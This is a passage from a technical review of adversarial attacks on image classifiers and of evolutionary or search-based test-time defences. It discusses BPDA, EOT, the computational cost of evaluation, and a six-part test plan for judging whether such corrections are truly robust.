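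| Transformation | Budget | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 evaluations | ImageNet success | ImageNet evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |
| TVM | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 | not tested | not tested |

Bit-depth reduction seldom stopped the attack, but it multiplied the median number of evaluations by about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. ZOO succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images with bit-depth reduction and on none with JPEG compression, probably because rounding hides the tiny score changes it relies on.

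TVM was harder to attack because it is random, so Alzantot and colleagues averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 runs, which accounts for most of the increase in evaluations. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier predicted the target class three times in a row. But TVM reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 40% when they used it without retraining the classifier. The budget of 0.15 for JPEG and TVM is nearly five times the usual 8/255, so the last two rows are weak evidence of how these transformations would perform against smaller perturbations.

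### Smaller search spaces

A defender can also use the coarse-grid method. With a 96-by-96 grid on a 299-by-299-pixel image, each grid point covers a block of about 3 by 3 pixels. The search then needs less computation, but it is limited in what it can undo. If the attacker's changes had random signs from pixel to pixel, the best single correction for each block would remove, on average, only one ninth of their squared size. The coarse correction might still restore the right label by moving the classifier's scores in another direction, but it would then work more like a second attack than a repair, and its success would depend even more on the proxy objective.

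The search space is much smaller if the defender only chooses a few filter settings. With 20 possible strengths for a blur and 20 for a colour reduction, there are 400 combinations, and the defender can score all of them in 400 passes, a fifth of the 2,000 used by the genetic search. However, neither filter can restore detail that the attacker has removed, and strong settings also remove detail that the classifier needs.

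An evolutionary algorithm can search a random low-dimensional subspace of a large space. Sójka and colleagues did this for a network's normalisation parameters, where Niu and colleagues had seen CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, fail almost completely. They used CMA-ES to optimise 2,304 numbers and a fixed random projection to turn these into changes to all 24,576 parameters. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 67.0%, compared with 55.5% without adaptation.

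Choosing the slice using the directions that mattered most in gradient descent gave a worse result, 64.8%. Sójka and colleagues attribute this to some directions affecting the objective far more than others, which slows CMA-ES down. A similar projection might work for pixel corrections, but a random slice may contain no good correction if the defender's budget is small.

### Comparisons on the same task

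The closest comparisons of how much computation the two kinds of search need come from experiments on test-time adaptation to blur, noise and other natural corruption. These experiments don't measure robustness to attackers, because the corruption is not adversarial and the same kind usually affects many images in a row.

In the prompt experiments of Niu and colleagues, CMA-ES beat gradient descent by 0.8 points on the better objective, using 28 forward passes per image. Gradient descent with one step per batch would need about three by the count used here, so CMA-ES used roughly nine times the computation.

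Niu and colleagues also show that their full method works with smaller populations. With two candidates, it matched TENT's accuracy of 59.6% in almost the same time (255 seconds against 259). With six, it matched SAR, another gradient method, at 62.7%, but took 740 seconds against SAR's 517. Both comparisons favour CMA-ES because its objective was better than the entropy objective that TENT and SAR used.

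Wang and Wang compared several methods on one graphics card, using 5,000 images for each of 15 types of corruption. EATA is a gradient method that minimises entropy on selected images. FOZO, their own method, estimates the gradient by comparing the loss after adding a random change to the prompts with the loss after subtracting that change from the original prompts. It averages 14 such estimates, which takes 28 forward passes.

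| Method | Search | Accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 55.57% | 94 s | 819 MiB |
| EATA | Gradient | 61.35% | 218 s | 5,496 MiB |
| Niu and colleagues | CMA-ES | 61.32% | 2,391 s | 831 MiB |
| FOZO | Estimated gradient | 62.67% | 2,351 s | 831 MiB |

CMA-ES took 11 times as long as EATA to reach the same accuracy. FOZO did slightly better than CMA-ES in about the same time, although its objective also differs a little. With only two passes per image, FOZO reached 59.5% accuracy and CMA-ES reached 58.1%.

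Sójka and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they adjusted normalisation parameters using CMA-ES in their random slice and using an estimated gradient. CMA-ES reached 67.0% and the estimated gradient 66.3%, with up to 28 forward passes each. The estimated-gradient method comes from *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which normally uses two passes and describes 28 as impractical for real-time use. *ZOTTA* (2026), another method that estimates gradients, criticises earlier forward-only methods because they can adjust only a few parameters. Neither kind of search is clearly better without true gradients.

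Sójka and colleagues also cut the running time from 10.3 to 5.4 hours by pausing the search when its average solution changed little between batches and resuming it when the images started to look different. Defenders could not expect the same saving against ordinary attacks, because an attacker computes a new perturbation for each image and the previous solution may not help.

The strongest practical reason to use forward-only search is that some networks cannot run a backward pass. Some chips have fixed weights, and many small devices use quantised networks, which store numbers in only 6 or 8 bits and have no useful gradient through the rounding. Even there, computing time is a problem. On a small embedded computer, Sójka and colleagues measured 0.45 images per second for methods that ran 28 passes on every image. At the same speed per pass, a correction with 2,000 passes would take more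 than two minutes.

### What cost does to testing

Testing a defence requires running it many times. Croce and colleagues attacked the anti-adversary defence with 10,000 queries per image. The same attack on a genetic correction that uses 2,000 forward passes per query would take 20 million forward passes per image.

The times in the table assume the speed Niu and colleagues measured for plain forward passes, which was 50,000 images in 119 seconds on one graphics card.

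| Target | Passes per query | Passes per attacked image | Time per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 1 | 10,000 | 24 seconds | 7 hours |
| 20-step gradient correction | 61 | 610,000 | 24 minutes | 17 days |
| Genetic correction | 2,000 | 20 million | 13 hours | 18 months |

Using a smaller network or dividing the images among many processors would save time, but the ratios would stay much the same. An attacker with the weights could instead use BPDA and EOT. With 100 steps and 16 runs of the defence per step, this attack takes at least 3.2 million forward passes, or about two hours per image.

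Researchers respond to such heavy computation by testing less. Alzantot and colleagues tried TVM only on CIFAR-10 because it was so slow. With 50 test images and a true robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains reported for test-time defences. With 1,000 images it is 1.6 points. Shortening the attacks to save computation is worse than using fewer images, because it makes the defence look stronger, whereas a small sample can err in either direction.

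The computation required does not necessarily protect the defender either. If the attacker queries an online service, the service runs the 20 million passes. It can limit queries or charge for them, but it could do that with a static model too. A slow defence increases the computation for an ordinary classification and for an attack query by the same factor, so the attack still takes 10,000 times as much computation as a single classification.

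Testers can save computation by attacking a reduced version of the defence, as Croce and colleagues did with hedge defence. A genetic correction with ten candidates and five generations would take 50 passes, which would shorten the 10,000-query attack from 13 hours to 20 minutes per image. The tester would then run the full defence only on the perturbations found. Any that still succeed are failures of the defence, but this method might miss perturbations that a direct attack on the full version would have found.

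## Whether search-based corrections survive attackers who know about them

An evolved correction looks hard to attack for three reasons. PGD follows gradients, and a genetic algorithm provides none. Random mutations make the correction hard to predict. Each query also takes thousands of forward passes, so an attacker can make fewer queries.

Earlier defences relied on the same properties. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven appeared robust because of obfuscated gradients, which deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but did not eliminate the perturbations that fooled the model. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. None of the seven used evolutionary search, so these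 results suggest that search-based corrections may also be vulnerable but do not test them directly.

### Corrections with no usable gradient

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong input transformation should be random and non-differentiable. They expected median filtering to be weak, for example, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They preferred image quilting and total variance minimisation (TVM), which rebuilds the image from a random selection of its pixels.

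Quilting replaces the whole image with small pieces of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain. The defender stores a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For each part of the received image, the defence finds the most similar stored patches, picks one at random and joins it to its neighbours.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues had retrained the classifiers on transformed images, and the perturbations were about 6% of the image's overall size.

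| Attack | TVM | Quilting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM, one step | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| FGSM, repeated | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.4% | 30.5% |

Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences with two techniques. One of them, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with the missing gradient. The defended model computes f(g(x)), where g is the correction and f is the static model.

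1. Run the real correction to obtain g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x).
3. Apply this gradient to the uncorrected image x, as if g had changed nothing.

BPDA therefore usually replaces the derivative of g with that of the identity function, because g(x) is close to x. The attacker can also use any other differentiable function that resembles g. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. The attacker must still run the real correction in step 1. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, their attack on one defence failed and their attack on another became many times weaker.

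Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker maximises the average loss over all the values t might take. Since

∇E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)],

the attacker can run the defence several times, average the gradients and take one step.

Attacking quilting and TVM required both techniques. In the reproduction by Athalye and colleagues, the best transformation had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues considered, about 1% of the image's overall size. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and every image received the wrong class the attacker had chosen for it.

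### How far BPDA carries over to evolution

BPDA seems well suited to attacking an evolved correction, because the defender adds a perturbation d within a small budget, which keeps the corrected image close to the received one.

With a fixed random seed, the identity even gives the exact local gradient. The random generator determines the initial candidates, the crossover points and the mutations, and the received image only affects which candidates win. A tiny change to the image leaves all the winners the same, so the search returns the same d. (This ignores pixels that the defence clips to the valid range.)

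One step of an attack may change which candidates the search selects as parents. A different parent in an early generation leads to different offspring, so the search may end with a quite different correction. BPDA gives the attacker no information about these jumps.

In the six-coordinate example, BPDA computes its gradient on the static model, so it fails in the same way the transfer attack did. It never changes x₅ or x₆, which only the defence uses, and the defence keeps restoring the right class.

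Suppose the attacker now uses the same budget, 0.45, to target the choice of exemplar. The gradient of the squared distance to B minus the squared distance to A is 2(a − b), and its largest entries are for x₅ and x₆. Moving every coordinate against this gradient by 0.45 gives (0.15, 0.85, 0.15, 0.85, 0.55, 0.55). The squared distance is now 1.405 to A and 0.765 to B, so the defence corrects the image towards B and leaves it in the wrong class.

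EOT has the same blind spot, because its formula assumes that the distribution of t does not depend on the image. In an evolutionary search, it does. If P(d | x) is the probability that the search returns the correction d for image x, the gradient of the expected loss is

Σ P(d | x) ∇L(x + d) + Σ L(x + d) ∇P(d | x).

BPDA with EOT estimates only the first sum. The second sum describes how the attacker can change which correction the search returns. An attacker can approximate this second sum by weighting candidates smoothly instead of selecting winners, for example with weights exp(−J/τ), where J is a candidate's proxy objective. The ASK attack on nearest-neighbour search uses a similar replacement.

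### Evidence from other iterative corrections

BPDA attacks have had mixed results against several defences that search for a new correction for each input. PixelDefend uses a generative model to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the received one. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and they dismissed attacks on the complete system, citing the computation required and vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the search, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

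Defense-GAN resisted attack better. It uses gradient descent to find the closest image that a generator can produce, then classifies that image. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The actual, imperfect search changed some of them, so this attack did not work on the full defense. An attack using BPDA succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits. An evolutionary search that often misses the optimum could hinder attackers in the same way, but a better attack might still succeed.

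Testing with BPDA also overestimated the robustness of a purifier by Yoon and colleagues, which adds noise to an image and removes it in ten steps. Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT. Because every step is an ordinary pass through a network, Croce and colleagues could attack the purifier with real gradients, averaged over 200 runs, and accuracy fell to 33.7%. They warn that BPDA can be weaker against corrections with many iterations when it treats the correction as the identity to compute gradients.

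Another of their tests suggests that an attacker can sometimes succeed without computing gradients through the search. A defence by Chen, Li and Zhang optimises small additions to the network's internal activations for each image. Croce and colleagues reproduced it and measured 34.5% accuracy under a transfer attack at a budget of 2/255. They then ran the defence to obtain its additions, treated them as constants and computed the gradient of the final forward pass. Accuracy fell to 9.5% with 20 steps of PGD and to 5.6% with a stronger attack. The same method would work on an evolved correction as long as d changes little from one attack step to the next.

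### Randomness

Against a random defence, attackers must find a perturbation that works for most of the possible corrections. This is harder than fooling one fixed correction, but attackers can often do it by averaging gradients over several runs of the defence. The noise in the averaged gradient falls with the square root of the number of runs, so 16 runs reduce it to a quarter.

One of the 2018 defences randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that targeted a small sample of the possible resizing and padding patterns. They called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues applied expectation over transformation (EOT) to the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

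Random combinations can also offer less variety than their number suggests. Liu, DiValentin and colleagues tested random combinations of 33 image operations in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2024). Their system flags an image as attacked if processing it substantially changes the classifier's output. Against PGD attacks on an ImageNet classifier, 9% of the combinations detected no attacked images, and 32% detected fewer than half. Some of these weak combinations contained five or more operations. The order of strong and weak operations made little difference, so counting every possible order exaggerates how many different defences an attacker faces.

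Liu and colleagues also found PGD more effective than the BPDA attack that an earlier study had used to test such combinations. An attack designed for a defence should do at least as much damage as a generic one, so when it does less, testers should check whether the attack is flawed before concluding that the defence works.

Fixing the seed helps separate the effect of randomness from the effect of the correction. The tester runs the defence with a known seed, attacks that version and compares the result with the random version. If accuracy falls sharply when the seed is fixed, most of the robustness came from the randomness, and the defender might get the same protection from a source of noise that takes much less computation. For the contrastive correction, accuracy differed by only two points between the two versions.

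Fixing the seed in this way is a diagnostic rather than a realistic attack, unless the defender uses the same seed every time. In that case, an attacker who knows the seed can reproduce the entire search.

### Slowness

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. A defender may reasonably count the extra computation as a practical benefit, but it should not raise the defence's reported robust accuracy.

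Attackers can also avoid most of the computation by attacking a shortened version of the defence, as Croce and colleagues did with hedge defence. On the strongest static model, perturbations computed against the shortened version alone reduced accuracy to 61.1%. Adding the transfer attack lowered it by only another 0.1 points.

Shortening the correction may work less well for a genetic algorithm than for a gradient-based method. Five gradient steps usually head in the same direction as the start of a longer run, but a search with ten candidates and five generations may return a very different correction from one with 50 candidates and 40 generations. Before relying on a shortened search, the tester should run both versions on a few dozen images and compare the resulting labels. If they often disagree, the attack can start with the small search and increase its size in the last few steps.

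### Evolving the attack

Attackers can also use evolutionary search. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Mao, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the contrastive correction, use it to find sequences of existing attacks. Each attack starts from the image the previous one produced, and the total perturbation stays within the budget.

Each candidate is a sequence of attacks, each with its own strength and number of steps. With six attacks, an option to do nothing, and eight settings each for strength and steps, there are about 90 million sequences of three. The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective, to find sequences that leave the target model with low accuracy and need few gradient computations.

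On seven CIFAR-10 networks, the evolved attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than AutoAttack did, but it was faster, using 800 gradient computations per image instead of 4,850. On two ImageNet networks, it lowered accuracy by about two points more than AutoAttack did.

The gain was far larger for attacks without a fixed pixel budget. Two defences trained to tell birds from bicycles kept at least 95% accuracy against each of four types of attack. Evolved sequences that combined attacks of this kind, such as adding fog twice before perturbing the pixels, reduced their accuracy to 7.9% and 4.0%. A defence that survives separate attacks may therefore fail when an attacker combines them.

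On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the best evolved sequence left accuracy at 49.18%, compared with 50.02% for Bayesian optimisation and 52.09% for random search. But the comparison favours the genetic algorithm, which ran for three days on a graphics processor, while random search tried only 100 sequences in eight hours.

None of the 11 defences in these experiments used an evolved correction. Evolving an attack directly against one would take a lot of computation. The attack search scored each candidate on 4,000 images, and the best sequence had 200 steps. If the defence ran a genetic search of 2,000 forward passes at every step, scoring that one sequence would take 1.6 billion passes, or about 44 days on the graphics card that Niu and colleagues used. An attacker would do better to evolve the sequence on the static model and then apply it to the full defence. Sequences evolved on one adversarially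 trained network worked almost as well on several others, although Mao, Chen and colleagues caution that this may not hold for every defence.

### A test plan for an evolved correction

Croce and colleagues end their re-evaluation with a checklist for test-time defences. They recommend transfer attacks, black-box attacks, strong gradient attacks on the full defence, BPDA with several approximations, EOT or a fixed seed, and an attack designed for the specific defence. The checklist gives six tests for a correction found by evolutionary search.

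1. Transfer attacks. Compute perturbations on the static model and apply them to the defended one. Keep the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, even if it did not fool the static model. Try other networks as the source too, because the static model may itself have misleading gradients. For one of the nine defences, perturbations from a different network worked better than those from its own static model.
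2. Label-only attacks. Run an attack such as RayS on the complete defence and, with the same number of queries, on the static model. These attacks need no gradient, so the search cannot hide one from them. If accuracy is the same for both models, the correction is not helping.
3. The identity in place of the search. Run the real search in the forward pass and BPDA in the backward pass, and average over several seeds.
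4. A gradient optimiser in place of the search. Minimise the same fitness function with 5 to 20 gradient steps, differentiate through these steps and test the resulting perturbations on the evolutionary version. If the fitness function has no gradient, use a smooth approximation. The attack should also try averaging gradients over all the intermediate images, as Croce and colleagues did against Shi and colleagues' correction.
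5. A small search inside the attack. Use about ten candidates and five generations while computing the perturbation, then test it on the full search with new seeds.
6. An attack on the fitness function. Look for images that the classifier gets wrong but the fitness function rates highly, so that the search has little reason to change them. One way is to maximise L(f(x′), y) − λJ(x′) for several values of λ.

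The sixth test can miss attacks when used alone. The AID-Purifier paper reports using it with an attack that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's output, and this attack was no better than a generic one. Croce and colleagues then attacked the complete defence through BPDA, which was much more effective. An attacker does not need the correction to be small, as long as the image is still misclassified after correction.

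The six-coordinate example has the opposite problem. It passes the first and third tests, as shown above, and it also passes the fourth if the attacker keeps the hard choice between exemplars, because x₅ and x₆ then have no effect on the corrected score. Only an attack that accounts for the choice of exemplar reveals the weakness, and in a real system nobody may know in advance which test will reveal it.

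An image should count as robust only if it is classified correctly under every attack. Two attacks that each succeed on 30 of 100 images may therefore leave robust accuracy anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many images both attacks succeed on. For a randomised defence, the tester should report how many images the attack succeeds on at least once in ten runs and how many it succeeds on every time.

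Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of a failing attack: one-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones, black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has an unlimited perturbation budget. The last symptom is easy to check because an unlimited attacker can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If an attack still fails at that budget, its results at 8/255 are weak evidence of robustness.

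### Tests that the evolutionary systems have faced

The table applies this plan to the three systems described earlier: the detector by Gupta and colleagues, RAILS, and the artificial immune system (AIS) for face recognition. The detector evolves its filters and AIS trains its selection network before deployment, so tests that replace a search at test time do not apply to either.

| Test | Detector | RAILS | AIS |
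|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the static model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label-only attack | HopSkipJump, on digits only | Boundary attack | Evolutionary attack |
| Identity or similar approximation | BPDA on one fixed sequence, aimed at the wrong target | None known | Fixed projection in place of the selection network |
| Gradient optimiser on the same fitness | Does not apply | None known | Does not apply |
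| Small search inside the attack | Does not apply | None known | Does not apply |
| Attack on the fitness function | None known | ASK, on the first step only | None known |

AIS still has not been tested against the gradient-following attack through the selection network that did the most damage to its predecessor, PIN. RAILS has the largest gaps in testing because it is the only one of the three that runs an evolutionary search on each input.

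The results of the eight attacks in the 2021 *RAILS* paper already contain some warning signs. The table shows part of them for CIFAR-10, where the static model is an adversarially trained network. (This explains why it kept 32.57% accuracy under PGD without any correction.)

| Attack | Static model | DkNN | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 32.57% | 41.69% | 52.01% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 30.26% | 41.77% | 52.84% |
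| ASK, 8/255 | 34.21% | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Boundary attack | 37.81% | 64.2% | 70.6% |

The team describes PGD as the most damaging attack, but at the same budget ASK reduced RAILS's accuracy by 6.5 points more than PGD did. An attack that also accounted for the evolutionary step might reduce it further. AutoAttack was stronger than PGD against the static model but slightly weaker against RAILS. Other researchers saw the same pattern when they transferred AutoAttack's default output. At a budget of 28/255, where the changes are visible, the static model had 0% accuracy under PGD and RAILS still had 33.26%. The team could have raised the budget to check whether PGD ever succeeds completely against RAILS.

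Stronger tests of RAILS seem feasible. The team suggests saving computation by replacing the evolutionary step with a mean-field approximation, which tracks the average make-up of the population instead of individual examples. An attacker could use the real search for the forward pass and this approximation for the backward pass. If RAILS does take less than 0.1 seconds per image, a label-only attack with 10,000 queries would take at most 17 minutes per image, or about 12 days for 1,000 images on one machine.

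### Attackers with few queries or little knowledge

A defender's best reply is that many real attackers have neither the model's weights nor unlimited queries. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, such as the weights or random choices at test time, as long as the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. A claim such as "60% accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker with 500 label-only queries and no weights" would be weaker than a claim of full robustness, but precise and testable.

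Keeping the correction secret is a poor basis for claiming robustness. Kim and Um's 2026 tests on CLIP used attackers who knew nothing about the defences. Even so, a longer run of PGD left TTC with little robustness, and an attack designed to transfer between models cut MAC's accuracy by more than half. A correction may stop a careless attacker, but these results give little confidence that it would stop one who puts more effort into a generic attack.

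Limiting queries is more promising. Randomness makes each answer less reliable, so an attacker has to repeat queries, as Alzantot and colleagues did against TVM. The label-only attack on AIS provides some direct evidence, because its final change to the face was about 500 times larger in mean squared difference than without a defence.

The query limit would have to be strict, since NIST reported in 2025 that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It would also protect the static model, so the defender has to show that the evolved correction adds protection. The fairest test would plot accuracy against the number of queries for the static model, the evolved correction and simple random noise. If the noise did as well as the evolved correction, the defender could use it instead and save nearly all of the computation.
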